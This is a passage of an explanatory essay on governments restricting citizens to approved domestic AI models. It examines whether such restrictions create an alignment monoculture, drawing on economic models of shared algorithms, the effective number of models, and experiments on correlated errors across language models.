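# Restricting Citizens to Approved Domestic AI Models and the Risk of an Alignment Monoculture

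## What is restricted, and what the monoculture worry claims

Several governments limit which artificial intelligence (AI) models their citizens, companies or agencies may use. Some exclude models based on the developer's nationality, others require models to pass a test, and some do both. Under the strict form, an approved-model regime, a state body must approve a model before developers may offer it or people may use it, and domestic developers often get preference. Governments defend these limits mainly as security measures. Critics fear that the limits will leave a whole population relying on a few systems that give the same answers to contested questions and make the same mistakes.

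Critics call this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In AI, it means that many users depend on the same model, or on models similar enough to behave as one. Alignment is the shaping of a model's behaviour towards chosen aims and limits. In an alignment monoculture, many users depend on models with the same values instilled by training and the same faults from that training.

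### Where value choices enter a model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has written an answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that developers set through training rather than by hand. Developers don't write the model's position on abortion or the status of Taiwan into its code, but whether and how it answers a question about either still depends on value choices, which are people's earlier decisions about what a model will say, refuse, favour or treat as settled.

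Some of them enter with the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers collect and filter an immense body of text, then "pre-train" a model to learn its patterns. This produces a base model, which developers train further to build other models. Assumptions in the text are likely to carry over to the model. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, gives an example from Taiwan, where the national academy released a trial model in 2023 to improve the handling of traditional Chinese. When asked for the date of National Day, the model gave 1 October, which is China's. The developers, who had not intended this answer, blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of such models to make things up. Chavez thinks that training data from China probably made the problem worse.

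Developers shape a model more deliberately in post-training, when they turn the base model into an assistant with particular manners, refusals and priorities. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more than one outlook, cites evidence that post-training can narrow a model's range: base models came closer to the spread of human values than their post-trained versions did. The paper adds that the developer's chosen values then apply to every user, whatever that user's culture. If the finding holds widely, post-training is the most likely source of a monoculture in values. It is also a convenient stage for a government to influence, since it takes far less computing power than pre-training.

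The company running a service can also put instructions before every conversation, in text that users normally do not see. A bank might tell the model to discuss only the bank's accounts. A ministry might tell it to refer all questions about an election to the electoral commission. Changing these instructions takes minutes and does not change the weights. Many services also use a filter, which is separate software that blocks certain questions or answers. Two websites can therefore run identical weights but refuse different things, so an inspector who tests only the website may learn little about the underlying model.

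### Open weights and shared ancestry

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, users reach the model over the internet, and the developer can monitor, update or cut off their use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But Bengio and colleagues explain that the developer cannot recall copies or make anyone install a fix, and that a hostile user can remove the safeguards by further training. Companies that build on open weights also inherit any flaws in those weights.

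Open weights make it cheap for a country to build its own model. Taiwan's government built its TAIDE models by training Llama, from the American company Meta, on Taiwanese government and media texts, partly to counter the influence of Chinese chatbots. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained its first models from scratch but built its second version on Llama. Both count as domestic under most restrictions because the developer is a legal entity of the country, whatever base model it started from. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, reserves the term "strong" sovereignty for a wholly domestic supply of data, computing power, talent and energy. A state can fall far short of this even if it excludes every foreign developer from its market.

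Models can also be related without sharing any weights. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a "teacher" model, with or without its owner's consent, and trains a "student" to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues mention work that needed as few as 1,000 examples. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of leading American models. The committees present this as theft. Such harvesting also suggests that American and Chinese models may differ less than their nationalities imply. If so, excluding the Chinese models would reduce diversity less than a count of models suggests.

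### The ladder of restrictions

Restrictions differ in whom they bind and in how much they leave alone. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Restriction | What the state does | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | Forbids officials to use a named service on work phones and computers | All private use, including officials' own |
| Procurement ban | Forbids agencies to buy the model, or products that contain it | Purchases by private firms, unless they work for the state |
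| Ban in sensitive sectors | Keeps the model out of fields such as banking, energy or public records | Ordinary business and households |
| Compulsory filing of public services | Makes providers register a service, and often pass a test, before offering it to the public | Internal use within firms and research |
| Blocking of foreign services | Cuts off websites and apps | Foreign weights running on local machines |
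| Ban on downloading foreign weights | Forbids people to obtain a foreign model even for their own computers | Any domestic model |
| Closed list | Forbids every model that the state has not named | Nothing outside the list |

This order is rough, since a filing rule that nearly every applicant satisfies may constrain people less than a sector ban covering half the economy. Unlike a ban on named models, a closed list makes every new model illegal until an official approves it. Compulsory filing already works that way for companies that serve the public, though not for a researcher with a downloaded copy. The ban on downloads is probably the hardest restriction to enforce because, as the House Homeland Security Committee complains, anyone can rename a set of weights, adapt it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

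Most existing rules, including Russia's law of July 2026, fall below the top rung. The Russian law creates official categories of "sovereign" and "national" model and, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), lets the government define cases in which only those models are allowed, which gives it the power to impose sector bans. Before the law passed, Кодачигов (2026) reported in *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* ("Russia has dropped a ban on foreign neural networks") that, under the final draft, businesses would otherwise keep their freedom of choice.

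In the United States, the debate is about how strict any restrictions should be. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, without restricting the use of either. The House committees want more urgency. They found that companies were using Chinese open-weight models for ordinary tasks such as customer assistance, coding and stocktaking, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, however, has asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits, as Dille (2026) reported in December in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

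### The worry and the security case

People state the monoculture worry in many forms, most of them loose. As an argument it needs four premises.

1. Restriction leaves fewer models in use.
2. The models that remain share value choices.
3. They also share faults, so that they fail on the same cases.
4. The people who check them lose their independence.

If all four premises hold, a mistaken value or a technical fault reaches nearly everyone at once, and the people in a position to notice it either share the blind spot or have reasons to keep quiet. But each premise can fail separately. A ban on foreign models may draw new domestic developers into the market, which would make the first premise false, at least after a few years. Frazier expects the opposite, arguing that treating AI as a security issue leads governments to "funnel AI development through approved channels" and that the cost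 of advanced computing favours large firms with state backing. Frazier argues from incentives and does not measure how many models survived a restriction anywhere.

The second premise looks strongest where the approval test is about values. Russian law, for instance, requires sovereign and national models to comply with "traditional spiritual and moral values", according to the law firm summary *Russia adopted its first AI law* (sl.legal, 2026). The usual mechanism behind the third premise is that the models share a base model or a teacher model. The fourth concerns oversight capture, in which those who check a system come to depend on it, resemble it or serve it. For example, an auditor might need the ministry's licence to work, or use one of the approved models to test the others.

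Models in an open market may already be few and alike. To blame a restriction for a monoculture, a critic has to show that it made models fewer or more alike than they would otherwise have been.

The security case for restriction is that foreign models may leak data, carry hidden faults, serve another state's purposes, or be withdrawn by their makers or their makers' governments. Leakage is chiefly a danger of services that run on foreign computers, since a company can run open-weight models on its own machines. Hidden faults, however, are in the weights and remain wherever the model runs, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect the differences in how Chinese models behave.

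Withdrawal of access was hypothetical until June 2026, when the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days when the government lifted its controls. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, says people abroad concluded that Washington held a "kill switch". China may gain a similar power. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed export limits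 with leading developers. Users can keep running weights they have already downloaded, but they might never get the next version.

The two cases have more in common than their supporters tend to admit. The House committees argue that a company adopting a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. If so, this applies to models from any country, not just China, and a country that allows models from only five developers adopts the assumptions of those five developers.

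Formal treatments of the subject can miss this cost. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, model a government that chooses a degree of openness *O* between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full participation in international AI). The government maximises

*W* = α*S* + (1 − α) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*.

Here *S* is an index of sovereignty, and α is the weight the government gives it. The middle term is the benefit of openness, which *g* and *k* scale and which grows ever more slowly. The last is the cost of exposure to foreigners: *p* for each unit of openness, multiplied by the government's sensitivity to risk, λ. Setting the derivative with respect to *O* to zero gives

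*O*\* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*,

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. A government that cares more about sovereignty, or fears exposure more, should close further. Nothing in the formula registers how many models remain after closure, or how alike they are. Indeed *S* rises with "normative alignment", the embedding of national languages, values and priorities, so greater conformity among domestic models can only count as a gain. The monoculture worry amounts to the claim that *W* lacks a term.

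### Few suppliers, similar values, correlated failures

Discussions of monoculture conflate the number of suppliers, the similarity of their models' values, and correlated failure, so it is not obvious what the term should measure. Correlated failure means that several models fail on the same case more often than they would by chance. Suppose two models each get 5% of 10,000 cases wrong. Both will be wrong in about 25 cases if their errors are independent, and in 500 if their errors coincide completely.

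An invented example keeps the ideas apart. A country's hospitals use language models to calculate drug doses and to advise families on end-of-life care.

- In the first version, one company supplies every hospital, but it offers five models that separate teams trained on separate data. One gives most weight to the patient's wishes, another to the family's, another to prolonging life, and so on. Their dosing errors fall on different patients. Suppliers are few, and nothing else is wrong.
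- Now let there be twenty companies, each with a model trained from scratch, and let all of them follow the same code of medical ethics. Their advice to families is nearly identical, while their dosing errors remain scattered. Only the values are similar.
- Finally, keep the twenty companies but let their ethical advice differ as widely as before. All of them took their dosing data from one reference table, which contains a misprint. Every model recommends the same dangerous dose of the same drug. Here only the failures are correlated.

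Similar values and correlated failures can overlap. If the shared code of ethics in the second version contained a mistake, similar values would themselves be a correlated failure, which is what "alignment monoculture" refers to. A misprinted dose is wrong by anyone's standard, however, while people disagree about whether a given value is a mistake.

The number of suppliers is the easiest of the three to observe and the least informative. Taiwan's TAIDE and the second version of Singapore's SEA-LION were backed by different governments and served different languages, but both were built on Llama. In Russia, almost all the major models are based on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). A regulator there could approve a dozen domestic developers whose models all inherited the same faults from one foreign base model.

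## Theory: when fewer or more similar models do harm

A country may be no worse off with a dozen models that share inherited faults than with a dozen different ones. If the shared base model is more accurate than anything the developers could build separately, it seems sensible for all of them to use it and accept a small risk that all their models fail at once. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this reasoning holds, mostly by studying how firms hire.

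### Better for each firm, worse for both

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing goes badly wrong. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own human judgement or with an algorithm available to both. Both methods make random mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. The firms' human judgements go wrong independently, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

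The harm comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the next name on the list after the first firm has taken the top one. If it uses its own judgement instead, it ranks everyone left afresh and may find a strong candidate whom the algorithm placed fourth. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. The committee can hire the top two names on its list, or hire the first and meet again the next day to rank the others afresh. Under several standard models of ranking errors, meeting again gives a better second hire on average.

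To see how this leads to a joint loss, let *F*(A) be the expected value of the first firm's hire if it uses the algorithm, and *F*(H) if it uses human judgement. Let *S*(A, H) be the expected value of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used human judgement, and likewise for the other combinations.

1. A firm is equally likely to hire first or second. If its rival uses the algorithm, it therefore compares *F*(A) + *S*(A, A), from using the algorithm too, with *F*(H) + *S*(A, H), from using its own judgement.
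2. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, the firm prefers its own judgement, because a fresh opinion helps whoever hires second. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two sums are equal.
3. At that accuracy, the two hires are together worth *F*(A) + *S*(A, A) if both firms use the algorithm, which equals *F*(H) + *S*(A, H). If both use human judgement, the hires are worth *F*(H) + *S*(H, H).
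4. *S*(H, H) is larger than *S*(A, H), because a rival with poorer judgement leaves better candidates behind. The firms would therefore hire better people if neither used the algorithm.

If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but the joint result is still worse.

The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms, each firm's expected value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. But Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which the firms end up hiring people who cost more than they produce. The effect depends on the pattern of errors. Sharing makes no difference under one common model of ranking, and in an example with fifteen candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.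 If the algorithm is far better than human judgement, both firms should use it.

This result matters for an approved-model regime where users compete for the same scarce things, as when banks choose borrowers or employers choose staff. It has little bearing on a family asking a chatbot about end-of-life care, since one family getting an answer doesn't stop another from getting one. Defenders of restriction can also reply that the firms in the model choose the shared algorithm freely, so an open market can turn into a monoculture without state intervention.

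### People whom every model fails

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the loss to employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were more concerned with the applicants. Their "component-sharing hypothesis" is that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, tend to fail the same people. They measure this "outcome homogenization" with a ratio:

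*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates).

*H* is 1 when the models' failures overlap as much as they would by chance. If two models fail exactly the same 5% of people, *H* is 20. The measure divides by the overlap expected by chance because models that fail many people often fail the same person by coincidence.

In their first experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on German credit records and US census data to predict outcomes such as credit risk and health insurance. Some sets of models shared the same training examples, while others used different examples from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared examples usually failed more of the same people. The overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to chance, so an audit that compares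 only group averages could miss this overlap.

The results for shared base models were mixed. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a base model for images. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the photographs, and that CLIP's much larger training set kept the others from doing so.

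For text, they adapted a base model called RoBERTa, and the overlap depended on the method. It was greatest when they trained only a final layer on top of the base. It was lower, by about the same amount, when they retrained every parameter and when they used a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged. These were small models that sorted images and texts into categories, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. Still, they suggest that a regulator can't judge how alike two models are just from the base models they were built on. Two developers who start from Llama might produce models that fail in quite different ways, depending on their post-training.

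A monoculture has advantages even for applicants. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms, more applicants than jobs, and applicants who prefer some firms to others. If all firms rely on one shared score, anyone who scores well gets offers from every firm and picks a favourite. If firms score applicants independently, an applicant needs to impress only one firm to get a job, but it may not be the firm they wanted. On average, applicants get jobs they like better under monoculture.

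In this model, firms do worse when they all use the same algorithm to score applicants. When many firms judge independently, they collectively hire almost exactly the best candidates, provided that extreme misjudgements are rare enough. Under a shared score, a strong applicant whom the algorithm underrates may get no job. Because the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that inequality can grow if firms' rankings agree more closely about one group than about another.

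Peng and Garg's favorable result for applicants depends on the fixed number of jobs, because a job that one applicant loses goes to another. If every approved chatbot refuses to explain tenants' rights, no one else receives the answer that the tenants were denied. Their model also leaves out the possibility that a shared algorithm spreads a racial or social bias to every employer.

### The effective number of models

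A second opinion is less useful if it comes from a model that makes the same mistakes. The effective number of models measures this loss. Suppose a country has *n* models with equal error rates, and let *r* be the average correlation between their errors. At *r* = 0, knowing one model's mistakes doesn't help predict another's, and at *r* = 1, all the models fail on exactly the same cases.

Let σ² be the variance of a single model's error. When we average the errors of all *n* models, each model contributes σ² to the variance of the sum, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

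σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

For *m* independent models, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to five language models and traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from across the country do, because neighbours tend to be alike.

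Suppose a country has three domestic and three foreign models, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each group and 0.2 across groups. Six models make fifteen pairs, six within a group and nine across groups. The average correlation is (6 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.2) / 15 = 0.36, so the effective number of independent models is 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.36) = 2.14. If the government bans the foreign models, three remain with a correlation of 0.6, and the effective number falls to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 1.36.

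| Correlation between domestic and foreign models | Effective number before the ban | Effective number after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 2.73 | 1.36 |

The ban removes three models in every row, but the harm depends on how much the foreign models differed from the domestic ones. If they failed on the same cases, the country loses very little.

The formula also limits how much new domestic developers attracted by a ban could help. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. If the newcomers' errors also have a correlation of 0.6 with everyone else's, ten more domestic models raise the effective number only from 1.36 to 1.59, and a thousand would not raise it above 1.67. To get back to 2.14, the country needs newcomers that are less like the existing models.

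The effective number is a rough guide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated an effective number of 3.5 for ten automated judges of other models' answers (five models, each prompted in two ways). In their paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also doesn't give the chance that every model fails on the same case. Two models that each get 5% of cases wrong, with a correlation of 0.6, have an effective number of 1.25. Both are wrong in about 310 of 10,000 cases, compared with 25 if they were independent. Treating the effective number as a count of independent models, by raising 5% to the power of 1.25, would give only 236.

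### Several small failures or one large one

A second model's answer also helps only if somebody asks for it. Most people probably use one model and don't check its answers against another's. Among them, diversity limits how many people any one fault reaches, but this may not reduce the expected harm.

Suppose four suppliers each serve a quarter of the population, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The expected share of people affected is 4 × 1% × ¼ = 1%, the same as if one supplier with a 1% chance of a fault served everyone. But the single supplier's fault would affect the whole population, and this would happen in 1% of years. If the four suppliers fail independently, at least one fails in 3.9% of years, but the chance that all four fail in the same year is one in a hundred million.

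Which pattern is worse depends on how damage grows with the number of people affected. A health service may cope if a quarter of its hospitals lose their model, because the others can take patients, but not if all the hospitals lose theirs at once. If damage grows with the square of the share affected, four independent suppliers cause about a quarter of the expected damage that a single supplier causes. If their faults have a correlation of 0.6, the figure rises to about 70%, which removes most of the benefit.

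Other faults do their full damage as soon as one model fails. A terrorist who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one approved model that will give them, so this risk is almost four times as high with four suppliers as with one.

In *CyberInsecurity*, the computer security experts Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They feared "cascade failure", in which an attack takes over one computer and uses it to attack the next. The Slammer worm had spread quickly because nearly every target had the same flaw. They argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that works on the spares too. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

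Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity costs money (Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture*, 2003). An airline, he wrote, standardises its fleet because that makes it cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier identified three flaws in the argument of the 2003 report, which he had signed. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and defences, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. One system that experts have secured may be safer than two that less skilled staff look after. Using two systems also adds little diversity and gives attackers more ways in. Schneier still thought monoculture was dangerous, but he considered it more important to protect the systems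 already in use.

The US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers and asked a group of experts about the risk. A government drawing up a list of approved AI models faces much the same choice. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports that the group favoured going ahead. Experts could set up one approved configuration carefully, and the group believed that most attacks exploited poor configuration, though it had no data on this. It expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the software itself, a problem that a monoculture makes worse. To counter this, it proposed "artificial diversity", or randomly rearranging each copy of a program so that an attack designed for one copy crashes on another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) later argued that the usual warning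 about monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads".

The Air Force's reasoning supports an approved list if officials can test a few models much more thoroughly than users could test many. The remedy, rearranging each copy of a program, is harder to apply to AI models. Rearranging is safe because it leaves the program's function unchanged, so a model that recommends the wrong dose or presents a disputed claim as settled would do the same in every rearranged copy.

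### A uniform country in a more varied world

A restriction that makes each country more uniform can make the world more varied. Suppose ten countries have open markets and all use the same three models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. The effective number of models is then 1.36, both in each country and in the world. If every country then closes its market and permits only one model, which it has built itself, each country's effective number falls to 1. But if the errors of the ten national models have a correlation of 0.2, the world's effective number rises to 3.57.

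This gain depends on the countries building different models. If all ten adapt the same base model and the correlation stays at 0.6, the world's effective number of models is only 1.56, hardly better than before, and people in each country can no longer check one model's answers against another's.

The gain also goes to people other than the restricted citizens. A mistake that would have reached everyone stays within one country, and researchers with access to several national models can compare them. A citizen who may use only the domestic model gets none of this help with their next question. The term missing from Singh and Sengupta's formula could therefore be a harm to a country's own citizens and a benefit to everyone else.

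### How much agreement is too much

All these calculations assume that we know how alike the models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measured similarity depends on the measurer's choices.

One such choice is the baseline, which is how often models would agree if they were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. Based on accuracy alone, both should be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Their accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree on 76% of questions without any connection between them. An analyst who ignores difficulty would mistake the extra eight percentage points for monoculture.

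Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 exam questions. When they allowed for the difficulty of the questions, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so they recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under several of them.

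The choice of models to compare also affects how much excess agreement analysts find. They usually infer that a question is hard because many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, analysts will mistake it for difficulty. When Jo and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. A regulator who tests only approved models may therefore miss a monoculture because the models are all alike, and would need to include some banned models to detect it.

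The baseline matters less to a hospital that wants to know whether a second model will catch the first one's errors. The hospital needs the correlation between the two models' errors on its own cases, whatever the cause. A critic who blames a restriction for shared errors does need a baseline, because the foreign models would have gotten hard questions wrong too.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether developers who share one dataset can avoid failing the same people. Their proofs are about models that give yes-or-no answers, and the result depends on where the errors come from.

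Some errors come from randomness in the training process. Let *q* be the probability that one model fails on a particular person, and suppose it is below one half. Let ρ measure how much the model's answers change when the data changes but the random choices in training stay the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that if developers train *k* models on the same data with fresh random choices, the probability that all of them fail on this person is at most

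(2*q* + √ρ)^*k*,

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets they might have drawn. With *q* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the limit for five models is about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

Other errors come from gaps in the data. If the dataset happens to include no one from a small group of creditworthy borrowers, every model may reject the whole group, and training more models won't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure to γ requires a larger dataset than ordinary accuracy does, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

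Sharing a base model can also make it more likely that every model fails the same person. Suppose a base model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Models built on a sound base never fail on a given person, while those built on a flawed base each fail with probability 0.2. If three developers independently adapt the same base, all three models fail with probability ½ × 0.2³ = 0.4%. If they use three independent bases, that probability is (½ × 0.2)³ = 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues show that sharing a base never makes joint failure less likely when developers adapt their models independently in this way.

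The source of the training data may therefore matter more than the number of developers a government licenses. If a government makes a dozen approved developers train on the same official collection of texts, their models may all miss whatever it leaves out. A government that closes its market but pays for new data in languages that foreign developers neglect may get models that avoid errors foreign models make.

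## Experiments on whether different models fail together

A country loses less protection by banning foreign models if those models often make the same mistakes as domestic ones. Researchers compared hundreds of models and found that even models from competing developers share many mistakes, and that the most accurate models tend to share the most.

### When both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

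The measure used for the exam questions was error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It leaves out right answers because accurate models agree on those whether or not they have anything else in common. Suppose two models answer four-option questions independently, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If each is right half the time, they give the same answer to about 33% of the questions. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on about 81%. Overall agreement more than doubles, but error agreement is one third in both cases because the mistakes are still unrelated.

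On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random guessing would produce.

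Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because a plausible wrong option will attract models that have nothing else in common. Jo and colleagues found that most of the excess agreement in their exam data disappeared when they allowed for question difficulty. Some of the apparent mistakes are also faults in the exam. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and six of those seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option.

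Error agreement also leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore multiply two quantities:

share of failures with the same wrong answer = *J* × *E*.

Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, *J* is the fraction that both get wrong. Error agreement, *E*, is the fraction of those shared failures on which they give the same wrong answer. If at least one model fails on 100 questions and both fail on 40, *J* is 0.4. If *E* is 0.6, they give the same wrong answer to 24. Comparing their answers would reveal a disagreement on the other 76, so a second model can be a useful check even if error agreement is high.

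*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Disagreement among models also doesn't show which one is right. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models' errors seem to overlap less in arithmetic. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested five models on 500 calculation problems, the correlation between two models' successes and failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65.

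### Companies, architectures and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much error agreement rises when two models have something in common, holding the other listed factors fixed. The CVs have no single right answer, so for those they replaced error agreement with the correlation between the models' departures from the human ratings. The last row of the table is the sum of their three accuracy terms for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

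| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as having the same developer. On Hugging Face, a shared company and a shared architecture together add 0.142, nearly three times the effect of accuracy. Two models can share an architecture, the design of the network, without sharing weights, so a shared base model may have an even larger effect. The Hugging Face results probably apply better to a country whose developers mostly adapt open weights.

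In both leaderboards, most of the agreement remains when two models of average accuracy come from different companies (0.398 on Hugging Face and 0.602 on Helm). Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A regulator who approved both to preserve competition would have gained almost no protection against shared errors by adding the second.

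### Hiring and grading

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring to see how shared errors affect applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different language models to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

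Exclusion rose slightly when every employer used a model from the same company, or when each used some company's latest model, and much more when they all used the same model. If this holds elsewhere, cutting a list of approved models from twenty to five may do much less harm than cutting it from five to one.

In a second simulation, each employer had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, because they missed more of the strongest applicants. They did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed the drawback that their errors were more alike than those of a random selection. This favours an approval regime that admits the best models, including foreign ones.

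Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better under a single model, as Peng and Garg had predicted. A single model also reduced the advantage of people who could apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a single model, compared with about a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model on Helm as the answer key. A graded model got credit for a wrong answer if the judge had made the same mistake. Every judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Judges underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong wherever their own answers were mistaken.

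### Choosing models that fail differently

A regulator who wants a varied list of approved models needs to know which models make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou tried to predict this from ordinary chat answers, without an answer key. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models made by 20 providers, then tested whether differences between those answers predicted shared mistakes on ten sets of exam and reasoning questions.

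Their measure uses file compression. A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with the same patterns take up less space together than they do separately. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Suppose two answers each compress to 500 bytes. If they compress to 900 bytes when joined, the distance between them is 0.8, and if they compress to 600, it is 0.2. Answers can also look alike only because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled each answer's bytes, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the scrambled versions predicted. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text, which the researchers treat as a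 clue to how the models produce it.

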